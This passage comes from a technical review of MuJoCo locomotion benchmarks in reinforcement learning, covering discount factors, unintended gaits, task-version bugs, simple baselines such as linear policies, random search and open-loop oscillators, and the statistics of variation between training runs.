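At a discount factor of 0.99, the throw is the better policy by the measure that the algorithm maximises. Franceschetti and colleagues pointed out that the algorithms in the published results had found the best behaviour for their objective, but the papers had scored it by a different one. When the researchers raised the discount factor to 0.9999, TRPO, SAC, TD3 and TQC all scored above 300, although two were somewhat unstable. The researchers advised readers to reconsider any conclusion about reinforcement learning and direct search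 that rested on the earlier swimmer scores.

*Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) had already attributed the poor swimmer results to discounting, and beat DDPG, SAC and TD3 with a method that does not discount. That comparison changed both the method and the objective, so it could not isolate the cause. Franceschetti and colleagues provided stronger evidence by showing that the same algorithms could succeed.

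A discount factor of 0.9999 is risky on some tasks. Raising the factor from 0.99 to 0.9999 increases the value of a steady reward of 1 per step from 100 to 10,000, and a network needs much longer to learn such distant consequences accurately. In the tuning log of *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), which covers about 69 failed experiments on the half cheetah, 0.99 worked best, and even 0.995 and 0.985 lowered the return. The log covers one configuration that was also sensitive to many other changes, so the exact optimum may not carry over to other algorithms. Before Gym existed, some researchers chose the factor separately for each task. *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients* (2015) used 0.995 for a swimmer, 0.98 for a cheetah and 0.95 for a hopper. When a paper applies one value to the whole suite, its results depend partly on how well that value suits each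 body.

### Unintended gaits

The swimmer's throw also depends on where the task measures speed. According to Franceschetti and colleagues, the task uses the speed of the front joint instead of the centre of mass to simplify the calculation, and throwing the tail moves that joint sharply. Other researchers had moved the measuring point to the tip of the head, where the throw has little effect, and the problem disappeared without changing the discount factor.

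A half cheetah can keep earning reward after it falls, and Irpan published a video of one that had learned to move forward on its back. He guessed that the policy first learned to fall forward because that earned more reward than standing still, and then learned to give one strong push because the resulting backflip earned slightly more. By then, each attempt left the body on its back, where learning to wriggle forward was easier than learning to get up and run.

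Irpan distinguished this from *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns more reward than the intended behaviour would by following the reward function as written. His half cheetah learned a poor solution because the algorithm stopped exploring too early. A low return would correctly reflect that failure. But a middling return could come from a clumsy run on two feet or an efficient crawl on the back, and readers can't tell which from a table of scores.

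Researchers who care about posture have to add a posture term to the reward. *FlowOpt Policy* (2026) uses the standard half cheetah body but penalises a low or tilted torso, so its returns are on a different scale from Gym's.

The humanoid has produced the widest variety of gaits. When Mania and colleagues trained it with 100 random seeds, they found policies that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. These gaits appeared in the runs that learned slowly. They are valid solutions under the task's reward, so a high score doesn't show that a humanoid has learned to walk in any ordinary sense.

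### Versions and bugs

Some of the rules above have changed since 2016. The table combines the release history in the Farama Foundation's announcement of version 5 with the notes on the foundation's task pages.

| Version | Main changes | Known faults |
|---|---|---|
| v0 (2016) | First release | Several configuration errors |
| v1 (2016) | Corrected those errors, raised the limit to 1,000 steps for the robot tasks and added reward thresholds | |
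| v2 (2018) | Moved to a newer simulator interface | Contact forces of zero with MuJoCo 2.0; unequal friction on the walker's feet |
| v3 (2018) | Let users change reward weights and ending rules | The same as v2 |
| v4 | Moved to MuJoCo's official Python module, removed those options and dropped the ant's contact forces by default | Humanoid contact cost always zero; unequal friction on the walker's feet |
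| v5 | Restored the options and the contact costs, corrected the bonus and the friction, and allowed other robot models | |

Users in GitHub's *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* thread noticed that with MuJoCo 2.0, 84 of the ant's 111 observations were always zero. These were the contact forces, so the penalty for them was zero too, and the humanoid had the same fault. Two papers could therefore both report results on "Ant-v2" when the contact forces worked in only one paper's experiments. A separate bug also made the humanoid's contact cost zero throughout version 4.

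Before version 5, the humanoid, ant, walker and pendulum received the survival bonus even on a step in which they had fallen. Under the default rules a fall ends the episode, so the fault added at most 5 points to a humanoid's return and 1 point to the others'. It mattered more for learning, because an untrained body falls within a few dozen steps and the final step gives the clearest signal of failure. The Farama Foundation reports that correcting the fault made learning faster.

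The walker's body had a fault in versions 2 to 4. Its left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9, according to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page. Algorithms had to find a gait for a body with one foot more slippery than the other, probably without researchers knowing it. Version 5 sets both coefficients to 1.9. A policy trained on the old walker may therefore stumble on the new one, and an algorithm's return on the old walker does not show how fast it would make the new one walk.

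These changes are the reason not to pool scores from different versions. If an older algorithm's humanoid score comes from version 4 and a newer one's from version 5, only the newer score includes the penalty for contact forces. The difference between the scores then reflects both the algorithms and the rules, and separating the two effects requires running both algorithms on the same version. One participant in the GitHub thread said that comparisons within a single set-up remain as valid as before. Another worried that an algorithm might win under one simulator version and lose under another, but gave no example.

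Of the three tasks, the half cheetah has the old scores that are easiest to compare with new ones, because the Farama Foundation's notes list no change to its reward, default observation or ending rule from version 2 to version 5. But the simulator, MuJoCo, did change. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which includes experiments on the half cheetah and a cart and pole, reports that the MuJoCo version made a significant difference in attempts to replicate other papers.

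Even the version number doesn't fully identify a task. The humanoid's body changed slightly in release 0.21.0 of Gym without a change to the task's version numbers, and the Farama Foundation warns that results from before and after are not comparable. Since version 3, users have also been able to change the rules without changing the name. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) used the "v3" ant with the survival bonus and both penalties set to zero, and ended an episode only after the ant had been upside down for a second. The paper states these changes clearly, but anyone who listed its scores alongside standard "Ant-v3" results would be comparing different tasks.

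### What the tasks leave out

These tasks also leave out some difficulties, such as *sparse reward*, where the agent receives nothing until it has achieved something. The half cheetah's reward changes with every small change in speed, so even random movements show which direction is better, and exploring well over long periods does little to raise an algorithm's score. Irpan discusses a 2016 experiment that made this reward sparser and trained the half cheetah with TRPO and an added method for exploration. About a quarter of the runs still ended with a reward near zero.

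The tasks also have almost no *hidden state*. According to the Farama Foundation's overview, the observations consist of positions and velocities, which together determine how the body will move next. They mainly omit the distance covered, which does not affect movement on flat, uniform ground. A policy can therefore act on the current observation alone, without memory. Pardo and colleagues showed that the time remaining is hidden, but the designers do not seem to have intended that as a challenge.

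The observations are exact, with no sensor noise. Only the starting position and velocity are random, and from a given start the same actions always produce the same movement. An algorithm that learned to filter unreliable measurements would gain nothing from that ability on these tasks.

The tasks also have no *delay*. The simulator pauses while the policy computes an action, then applies it at once. A planner that takes a second to compute each action therefore gets the same return as a network that takes a fraction of a millisecond, if both choose the same actions. A physical robot keeps moving during the computation, so it might fall before the slower planner produced an action.

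The goal in these tasks never changes. The half cheetah and the ant always run in the same direction, and the pole always has to stay up. An ant that could run at 8 metres per second in one direction might be unable to turn round, and this would not lower its return. By contrast, Pardo and colleagues built a task in which a ball pushes a cube to a target. Each success earns 1 point and moves the target to a new random place, so the reward is sparse and the policy has to get the goal from its observation.

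## How well very simple controllers do

Exact observations, a reward at every step and a fixed goal all make a task easier, and one way to find out how much easier is to try a crude method on it. Suppose an algorithm with several neural networks and a large store of past experience reaches a return of 2,000 on the half cheetah. If a method with neither also reaches 2,000, that score is no evidence that the task requires them. A score that no simple method can reach is some evidence that the task requires a more complex algorithm, although it doesn't show which part of the algorithm made the difference.

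### Guessing the weights

The crudest method is to draw a small neural network's weights at random and run the network as a policy without training it. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) tested this in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*. One of their tasks was CartPole, a Gym task closely related to the inverted pendulum, in which the policy can only push the cart left or right with a fixed force. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, and an average score above 195 counts as solving the task.

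Oller and colleagues guessed 10,000 policies for CartPole, an inverted pendulum task, and ran each for 20 episodes. The policies only compute weighted sums of the four observations, yet more than 3% of them solved the task. At that rate, guessing 100 policies gives about a 95% chance of finding one that works. The researchers concluded that CartPole is trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated algorithms. They did not try the running tasks, where a policy has far more weights and a guess is probably much less likely to work.

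### Policies that are weighted sums

A weighted sum of four numbers is enough to control the cart when the pole's tilt is small. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) tested whether weighted sums are also enough for running. Its *linear* policy computes each torque as a weighted sum of the observations plus a constant.

They also tried a slightly richer policy, which they called a *radial-basis* or RBF policy. It first turns the observations s into a longer list of numbers y:

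yᵢ = sin(Σⱼ Pᵢⱼsⱼ/ν + φᵢ)

P and φ are random and stay fixed, and ν sets the scale. Each torque is a weighted sum of the y values, and training adjusts only the weights in that sum. Both kinds of policy were trained with the natural policy gradient, a close relative of TRPO, and their scores were compared with those on the OpenAI Gym website for neural networks trained with TRPO.

| Task | Linear | RBF | Neural network (TRPO) |
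|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| Half cheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The linear policies beat the networks on the swimmer and came within 15% of them on the other five tasks. The RBF policies beat the networks on every task except the ant. The policies differed more in how fast they learned. The linear policy needed 11,250 episodes to reach a return of 3,430 on the half cheetah, while the network needed 4,250. The linear policy needed 39,240 episodes to reach 3,580 on the ant, while the network needed 73,500.

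The table shows that a policy without any hidden layers can reach the scores that TRPO was known for in early 2017. Better-tuned networks might have scored higher, so linear policies may not be as good as networks can be.

Rajeswaran and colleagues then disturbed the trained bodies. The walker walked well if it started upright and close to its usual gait, but even small disturbances made it fall, and it could not get up. The swimmer could not turn back when they changed its heading. They attributed these failures to the tasks' narrow range of starting positions and to early termination. A policy trained this way only practises states close to one gait, so it learns nothing about what to do elsewhere. Staying close to one gait may also explain why weighted sums are enough. When a body deviates slightly from a repeated movement, the right correction is roughly proportional to the deviation,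 as it is for a pole that is almost upright.

To test the explanation, they rebuilt four of the tasks. Some episodes began with the body lying on the ground or facing the wrong way, no episode ended early, and the hopper, walker and ant lost reward when the torso was at the wrong height. Policies trained from these varied starts coped best with a half-second shove, although they had not been pushed during training. The new walker task also distinguished between policies better than the standard one, even though the body was the same. An RBF policy with 500 sine functions scored highest and a neural network came second. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient.

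### Random search, step by step

Mania and colleagues kept the linear policy and simplified the learning algorithm as well. Their *augmented random search* looks only at the total return of each episode, so it needs no discount factor and no estimate of future reward. For the half cheetah, the policy is a table M of 6 × 17 = 102 weights, one for each pair of torque and observation. All the weights start at zero, which leaves the motors off. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

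1. Draw N tables of random numbers, each the same size as M. Call each one δ.
2. For each δ, run one episode with the weights M + νδ and another with M − νδ, where ν is a small number. Record the two returns, r₊ and r₋.
3. Rank the random tables by the better of their two returns, and keep the best b of them.
4. Update the weights: M ← M + (α/bσ) Σ (r₊ − r₋)δ, where the sum runs over the tables kept, α is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of their 2b returns.

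Suppose σ is 100. A random table with returns of 1,200 and 1,000 gets a factor of (1,200 − 1,000)/100 = 2, so M moves towards it. One with returns of 1,000 and 1,050 gets −0.5, so M moves a little way in the opposite direction.

Dividing by σ keeps the updates from growing too large. Once the humanoid walks well, a small change to the controller's weights can make it fall early, so the returns become more spread out. Mania and colleagues found that without the division, the updates after 300 rounds would be about a thousand times larger than at the start.

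The algorithm also normalises each observation by subtracting its running average and dividing by its running standard deviation. Otherwise, the same change to a weight would affect the action far more for an observation that ranges from 90 to 100 than for one that ranges from −1 to 1. Mania and colleagues could not train the humanoid without this step. Keeping only the best tables mattered most for the walker and the ant. With it, the walker needed 24,000 episodes to reach a return of 4,390, instead of 89,600.

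Augmented random search does learn, despite its name. Oller and colleagues point out that some published "random search" methods improve a policy step by step, much as gradient methods do, and so are not a neutral measure of a task's difficulty. Success with augmented random search shows that a simple learner is enough for a task, which is a weaker finding than the one about CartPole.

### How random search compared

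Mania and colleagues trained with three seeds per task and read the other algorithms' scores off published graphs, so those scores are approximate. Each score is the highest average return reached within the given number of steps.

| Task | Million steps | Random search | PPO | TRPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 361 | 110 | 120 | – |
| Hopper | 1 | 3,047 | 2,300 | 2,000 | – |
| Half cheetah | 1 | 2,345 | 1,900 | 0 | – |
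| Walker | 1 | 894 | 3,500 | 1,000 | – |
| Hopper | 2 | 3,306 | – | 1,250 | 3,000 |
| Walker | 5 | 4,205 | – | 800 | 3,500 |
| Half cheetah | 10 | 5,024 | – | 1,800 | 11,500 |
| Ant | 10 | 2,072 | – | 0 | 2,500 |

Random search beat TRPO in seven of the eight comparisons and PPO in three of four. It scored higher than SAC on the hopper and the walker, but lower on the ant, and it got less than half of SAC's score on the half cheetah.

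The best linear policies that Mania and colleagues found in any run scored 6,722 on the half cheetah, 5,146 on the ant and 11,600 on the humanoid. The humanoid score, from an older version of the task, is slightly above the 11,239 that DR.Q reached in 2026. A linear policy can therefore score about as well on the humanoid as a leading recent algorithm. But the random search that found these policies was far less sample-efficient. It needed 142,600 episodes to reach a return of 6,000 on the humanoid, while DR.Q trained for a million steps. On the half cheetah, the best linear policy scored less than half of TD7's 17,433.

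### Why long episodes favour random search

*Exploration in Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2018), a short reply to Recht and his co-authors, explains these results by counting the random choices that each kind of algorithm makes. PPO and TRPO explore by varying the actions. The walker has six motors and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so these algorithms make 6,000 random choices per episode and have to work out which of them helped. Random search varies the weights only once per episode. The paper counts this as 17 choices, the number of values in each observation. A full linear policy for the walker actually has 6 × 17 = 102 weights, which is still far below 6,000.

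If this explanation is right, random search should lose when the policy has many weights and the episodes are short. A test of this prediction used handwritten digit recognition, with one decision per episode and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The network had 21,840 weights. REINFORCE, a simple forerunner of PPO that varies its actions, clearly outperformed random search.

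Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, turned the count into a theorem. They asked how many samples an algorithm needs to get within a tolerance ε of a point where small changes to the weights no longer improve the return. For a policy with d weights, p motors and episodes of H steps, they proved that:

- exploring in the weights needs at most on the order of d²/ε³ samples
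- exploring in the actions needs at most on the order of p²H⁴/ε⁴ samples

Only the second bound depends on episode length. The bounds are upper limits under simplifying assumptions, so they don't predict how long a particular run will take. But in experiments on Gym tasks, exploring in the weights did better as episodes became longer, which is consistent with the bounds.

The analysis covers simple forms of exploration, whereas algorithms such as SAC also learn to estimate future reward. These estimates help identify which actions affected the reward and may explain why SAC held up better than TRPO. Random search therefore succeeds partly because these tasks have 1,000-step episodes and few enough observations for a small policy. A policy that controlled a robot from camera images would need far more weights, and random search would lose much of this advantage.

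### Running without sensors

A linear policy still reacts to the body's movements. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tried policies that do not react to anything. In an *open-loop* policy, the movement depends only on the time since the episode began. Each joint i follows a sine wave:

qᵢ(t) = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

Here qᵢ is the target angle of joint i at time t, aᵢ is the size of the swing, bᵢ is its centre and φᵢ shifts its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θᵢ advances at one rate while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can swing forward faster than it pushes back. All the joints share these two rates. A half cheetah policy therefore consists of at most 19 numbers. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser, chooses them by trying many sets and comparing the returns.

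Raffin and colleagues trained these oscillators and four learning algorithms on five Gym tasks, with ten runs of a million steps each. The table gives the mean returns.

| Task | Oscillators | Random search | PPO | DDPG | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 356 | 267 | 334 | 25 | 240 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,538 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 4,039 |
| Half cheetah | 2,400 | 2,195 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 10,538 |
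| Walker | 1,508 | 444 | 1,817 | 563 | 3,192 |
| Ant | 1,235 | 1,241 | 796 | 265 | 4,514 |

Overall, across the five tasks, Raffin and colleagues judged the oscillators comparable to PPO but worse than SAC, which beat the oscillators on every task except the swimmer. They report exactly the same PPO result, 1,817 with a standard error of 312, for both the hopper and the walker, so at least one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

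The survival bonus also inflates some of these scores. On the ant, the oscillators earned little beyond the bonus, and PPO scored lower than an ant with its motors off. The hopper and the walker also earn 1 per step for staying upright.

The half cheetah has no such bonus and gives the clearest result. A return of 2,400 means the body ran at 2.4 metres per second or more. When Raffin and colleagues removed the timing shifts and used a single rate, so that all six joints swung in step, the return was still 2,221, higher than PPO's 1,770. A PPO score at that level is therefore no evidence that the policy has learned to respond to the state of the body. With three times as many steps, the full version of the oscillators reached 4,003.

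Other tasks needed more of the equation's terms. The swimmer moved backwards and scored about −100 without the timing shifts. The hopper's return fell from 1,241 to 986 when its controller used a single rate.

Raffin and colleagues also tested the trained policies with noise and random pushes. SAC's returns dropped quickly when they added noise to the first observation, while the oscillators, which do not use it, were unaffected. When they added the noise during training as well, SAC learned to ignore that observation and still scored well, so the original SAC policy had come to depend on an observation it did not need. Random pushes, about 50 per episode, reduced the oscillators' returns because an open-loop policy cannot correct a stumble.

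No open-loop policy could master the inverted pendulum, because the pole starts with a tiny random tilt and the correct push depends on the direction of the tilt. In this respect the pendulum is a more demanding test than the half cheetah, which can run without feedback.

### Controllers written as programs

The most recent simple controllers combine random search with a language model. Ahmed and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 40 steps of random movement, without a description of the physics, and asked it to write 14 short formulas that might be useful for control. For the half cheetah, it wrote formulas for quantities such as the height and tilt of the torso, the forward speed and the difference between the front and back legs, along with two waves that depend only on time. Augmented random search then fitted one weight for each formula at each of the six motors, 84 in total. Ahmed and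 colleagues repeated this with six sets of formulas per task and kept the best.

The inverted pendulum controller scored 1,000, the maximum. The half cheetah's return of 3,959 is well above the 2,400 that the oscillators reached in a million steps, but about the same as their 4,003 after three million. Most of the larger weights were on formulas about the body's current state rather than the two waves. The half cheetah's return is also slightly below the 4,149 that Rajeswaran and colleagues got with a linear policy on the raw observations. The training budgets differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the formulas improved on the raw observations.

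Ahmed and colleagues caution that some of the other returns came mostly from the survival bonus. Their hopper scored 1,155 but travelled only 1.46 metres, and their ant scored 1,004, which is about the score for standing still. The methods they compared against were also weak. One of them, a planner with access to the true simulator, scored only 893 on the half cheetah and 42.5 on the inverted pendulum, so beating it is little evidence of how the programs would compare with SAC.

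### Whether the simulator makes running easy

In a blog post about the random search experiments, Recht (2018) concluded that "these MuJoCo demos are easy" and that conferences should stop judging papers by small differences on them. He partly blamed the simulator. Walking is hard to control because forces change abruptly when a foot touches the ground, and MuJoCo smooths that change. The smoothing lets the simulator run fast, but it also lets a policy succeed with movements that might fail on a real machine. As evidence, he showed videos of four humanoid gaits that score above 6,000. None of them looks realistic, and he called the gait that scored 11,600 "very goofy".

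If Recht is right, a higher score may partly measure how well an algorithm finds and uses the simulator's inaccuracies. Mania and colleagues likewise warned that one algorithm might beat another by exploiting peculiarities of the simulator.

The videos are inconclusive, because odd gaits can have other causes. The reward doesn't depend on how a gait looks. The motors may also be too strong, since Rajeswaran and colleagues found that weaker motors and heavier bodies produced more realistic movement in the same simulator. The success of linear policies isn't specific evidence for smoothed contacts either, because the narrow range of starting positions could also explain it. A direct test would be to run the same policies with harder contacts and measure how much return they lose, but Recht did not describe one. His conclusion that the tasks are easier than researchers had assumed is better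 supported than his explanation of why.

### Objections to the comparisons

Mania and colleagues removed the survival bonus during training, and so did Raffin and colleagues when they ran random search. The other algorithms trained on the standard reward, so differences in scores on the hopper, walker, ant and humanoid could come from the reward as well as the algorithm. The half cheetah and swimmer results do not have this problem, because those tasks have no survival bonus.

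The scores read off graphs are a more serious weakness. In one source, TRPO reached about 2,000 on the hopper after a million steps, and in another only about 1,250 after two million. On the half cheetah, the TRPO results that Rajeswaran and colleagues used passed 3,430 after 4.25 million steps, while Mania and colleagues list about 1,800 after 10 million. Scores for the same algorithm thus differ between sources by as much as many algorithms differ from each other. Mania, Guy and Recht replied in the NIPS version of *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* that published scores show earlier work in the most favourable light. This defence is fair when a score comes from a paper reporting its own algorithm, but weaker when it comes from a paper that used TRPO as a baseline to beat.

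Raffin and colleagues provide a partial check, because they ran all the algorithms themselves. Random search again beat PPO on the half cheetah, by 2,195 to 1,770. On the swimmer, PPO instead beat random search, by 334 to 267, once it used the higher discount factor that suits this task. PPO had reached about 110 in the graphs.

One of the three anonymous reviewers whose reports NIPS (2018) published objected that Mania and colleagues had used different versions of random search and different hyperparameters on different tasks. The reviewer argued that customised methods usually do well on specific problems, and that the strength of complex methods is their generality. The other two reviewers supported the paper. In the published version, Mania and colleagues acknowledged that linear policies and such simple exploration might be limiting on harder tasks. They also shifted their emphasis to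 evaluation, arguing that if a method this simple can match the leading algorithms under the usual rules, those rules are too weak to show what the more complex algorithms add.

The oscillators are even more specialised. Their designers already knew that running is a repeated movement and built this into the equation, whereas PPO has to discover it. The policy also relies on a separate controller that measures the joints' positions and speeds and turns the target angles into torques. The half cheetah therefore ran with measurements of its joints, but without any information about its torso or its speed along the track. Raffin and colleagues count the controller as part of the environment, because real robots usually come with one. They suspect that more sine waves could replace it, but did not test this.

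Even allowing for these objections, a half cheetah score of 2,000 is not evidence for a complex algorithm. Scores above about 7,000 are better evidence, since none of the simple controllers reached them and both SAC and DDPG passed 10,000 within a million steps. Something in those two algorithms helps on this task. Nonlinear policies may be part of the reason, since RBF policies scored 6,620 and linear ones 4,149 with the same training method. But the advantage does not necessarily carry over to other bodies. In the same experiments, DDPG beat SAC on the half cheetah but scored only 265 on the ant, about a fifth of the oscillators' score.

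## How much scores differ between identical runs

On the half cheetah, DDPG averaged 11,267 over ten runs and SAC averaged 10,538. If a researcher ran each algorithm ten more times with new seeds, SAC might come out ahead. How much weight DDPG's 729-point lead deserves therefore depends on how much scores vary when only the seed changes.

### One algorithm, two learning curves

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested whether averaging over five runs removes the variation between identical runs. They trained TRPO ten times on the half cheetah with the same code and hyperparameters, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve, as if comparing two algorithms. The two curves were clearly separated. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more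 than chance would explain, gave a p-value of 0.0016, meaning that a difference at least this large should occur by chance about once in 600 comparisons.

The same algorithm produced both curves, so the difference between them was due to chance. If the curves had been labeled as two different algorithms, readers would have concluded that one was better. The experiment resembled common practice, since many papers averaged over five runs or fewer.

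The experiment doesn't show how often this happens. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and most of them would mix good and bad runs more evenly. The p-value also makes the result look rarer than it is. Even the most extreme of the 126 splits would come up by chance about 0.8% of the time. A p-value as low as 0.0016 depends on the test's assumption that scores follow a normal curve.

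### Random search over 100 seeds

Measuring how often runs fail requires many more runs, and random search was fast enough to make that practical. On one machine with 48 processors, half of the humanoid runs reached a return of 6,000 within 21 minutes, while TRPO needed about a day. Mania and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments with 100 new seeds per task. Random search trained a good policy in about 70% of runs on every task except the walker, where it succeeded in 20%.

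Their three-seed results had shown little sign of this. They had tried many hyperparameter settings on three seeds and reported the best setting's results on the same seeds, so their choice of setting was partly fitted to those seeds. At a success rate of 20%, three new seeds would all fail about half the time and all succeed less than 1% of the time.

Mania and colleagues distinguished two kinds of bad seed. With some, random search learned slowly but would have found a good policy with more training. With others, it settled on a poor way of moving that small changes to the weights could not improve. The measured failure rate therefore depends partly on when training stops.

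The seed affected random search least on the half cheetah, but Henderson and colleagues got two different curves from TRPO on the same task. The amount of variation thus depends on the combination of algorithm and task, so a researcher can't measure it on one task and assume it is the same on others. Mania and colleagues noted that the paper introducing SAC had examined sensitivity to the seed only on the half cheetah.

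### Uncertainty about the mean and spread between runs

Suppose five runs of an algorithm on the half cheetah give returns of 1,000, 4,500, 5,000, 5,500 and 6,000. The mean is 4,400. The *standard deviation*, which measures how far single runs typically lie from the mean, is 1,981. The *standard error* measures how far the mean of the five runs is likely to lie from the mean of an unlimited number of runs. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 1,981/√5 = 886.

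Now suppose the researcher adds 95 runs, and the mean and standard deviation happen to stay the same.

| | 5 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,400 | 4,400 |
| Standard deviation | 1,981 | 1,981 |
| Standard error | 886 | 198 |
| 95% interval for the mean | 1,940 to 6,860 | 4,007 to 4,793 |

More runs give a much more precise estimate of the algorithm's mean score, but they don't make the algorithm more reliable, so someone who trains it once still risks getting a policy that scores 1,000.

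The standard error is the right number for judging whether one algorithm has a higher mean than another, but someone who can do only one run needs to know the spread. Papers often draw a shaded band of one standard error around a learning curve, and readers can easily mistake it for the range in which runs fall. With 100 runs, the band in this example would extend 198 points either side of the mean, although single runs typically lie about 2,000 points away.

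Variation also lets researchers raise a score by reporting only their best runs. Reporting the best three of the five runs would raise the mean from 4,400 to 5,500. Henderson and colleagues found that it was not uncommon for papers to report only the top few runs.

### How widely PPO and SAC vary

*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) reports the largest measurement of this spread on the Gym tasks. It covers PPO and SAC on 59 tasks, 11 from Gym and 48 from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 100 runs of each algorithm on each task. PPO runs lasted 10 million steps and SAC runs 1 million. Each run's score was its average return over all of training, which favours runs that learn early.

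The researchers first tested whether the 100 scores in each set followed a normal curve, as many statistical methods assume. About 68% of the sets departed significantly from normality, compared with the 5% or so expected if all of them had been normal. Some of these sets had a long tail on one side, and some had two separate peaks.

The distribution of PPO's scores across runs had two peaks on pendulum-swingup, a DeepMind task in which the policy must swing a pendulum up from below. About 30% of the runs failed, with scores near zero, and the rest mostly succeeded. At that failure rate, about one in six researchers who trained PPO five times would see no failures.

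The standard deviation describes such results badly. Suppose 70 runs score 800 and 30 score 0. A paper might report the mean and standard deviation as 560 ± 367, a range from 193 to 927. No run scored close to 560, and the range leaves out all 30 failures. An average learning curve has the same fault, because no single run followed it. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend plotting the individual curves and highlighting the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

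Their own measure of spread also uses percentiles:

spread = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

In the simplified example, the 5th percentile is 0 and the 95th is 800, so the spread is 80% on a task with scores from 0 to 1,000. Tanaka and Mahmood consider a spread of 5% a reasonable target because it was the largest they found when they trained image recognition networks 100 times each.

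Most Gym tasks, unlike the DeepMind ones, have no fixed limits on the score, so the researchers used the lowest and highest returns from their own experiments as the limits.

| Task | Lowest return | Highest return | Gap that counts as 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | −529 | 8,718 | 925 |
| Ant | −365 | 5,787 | 615 |
| Inverted pendulum | 7 | 1,000 | 99 |

These percentages depend on which algorithms were compared. TD7's half cheetah return of 17,433 is twice the maximum in the table, so including it would have turned a spread of 10% into about 5%, even though the runs were the same. For single tasks, Tanaka and Mahmood show the spread as bars in a chart, without giving the values. Across the 59 tasks, SAC's scores generally varied less than PPO's.

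A comparison on the DeepMind tasks also included TD-MPC2 and its predecessor, TD-MPC. All the reported scores are percentages of the maximum, averaged over tasks.

| Algorithm | Training steps | Median run | 5th percentile run | Spread, all of training | Spread, last 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29 | 21 | 29 | 33 |
| SAC | 1 million | 26 | 22 | 20 | 25 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 40 | 34 | 12 | 11 |
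| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 41 | 33 | 18 | 17 |

For PPO and SAC, the spread was wider at the end of training than over the whole run, so differences in how early the runs learned can't explain all of it. TD-MPC2's median run was slightly better than TD-MPC's, but its bad run was slightly worse. A researcher who can train several policies and keep the best might prefer TD-MPC2, while one who can train only once has some reason to choose TD-MPC.

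The two columns on spread cover only 21 of the 48 tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood left out every task on which at least one algorithm's 95th percentile run scored below 200, because an algorithm that always fails has a very small spread, and a small spread is good only if the typical score is high.

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger argued in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) that simple modifications can reduce the variation between runs. Tanaka and Mahmood tested one of these modifications, which rescales the signals entering the last layer of each network, and a similar, more common method. Both methods narrowed the spread of PPO's scores or raised them, especially when combined. For SAC, the spread mostly stayed the same or grew.

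### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

Few researchers can do 100 runs per task, and 3 to 10 is normal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) proposed statistics for such small numbers of runs, and many papers now use two of them.

The first, the *interquartile mean*, discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The five invented scores don't divide evenly into quarters, but dropping one from each end gives (4,500 + 5,000 + 5,500)/3 = 5,000. One unusually high or low run affects the interquartile mean less than an ordinary mean. The interquartile mean also uses more of the data than the median, which depends on only the one or two middle scores.

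To calculate the interquartile mean, researchers put the scores from all tasks on a common scale, pool them, and average the middle half. An algorithm with five runs on each of the five main Gym tasks has 25 scores, of which the calculation discards about six at each end. If all five ant runs failed, all five could be discarded, and the result would be the same whether their scores were zero or just low enough to be discarded. The interquartile mean therefore describes typical runs on typical tasks and is a poor measure of reliability. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, used the ordinary mean instead because it includes the worst runs.

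The second statistic is a *bootstrap interval*, which estimates the uncertainty of an average without assuming a normal curve. For the mean of five scores, the method has four steps:

1. Draw five scores at random from the five, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate their mean.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of these means.

One draw of five scores might be 1,000, 1,000, 5,000, 5,500 and 6,000, with a mean of 3,700. For the invented scores, the interval runs from about 2,600 to 5,600, much narrower than the 1,940 to 6,860 in the earlier table. With so few runs, it is probably too narrow. The method treats the five scores as the only possible ones, so it can't account for a kind of failure that did not occur in those runs.

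Agarwal and colleagues reduced this problem by resampling the runs of each task separately and computing one average over all the tasks. They checked the method on Atari games, using 200 runs of one algorithm as the ground truth. The resulting confidence intervals were about right with 10 runs per game but too narrow with 3.

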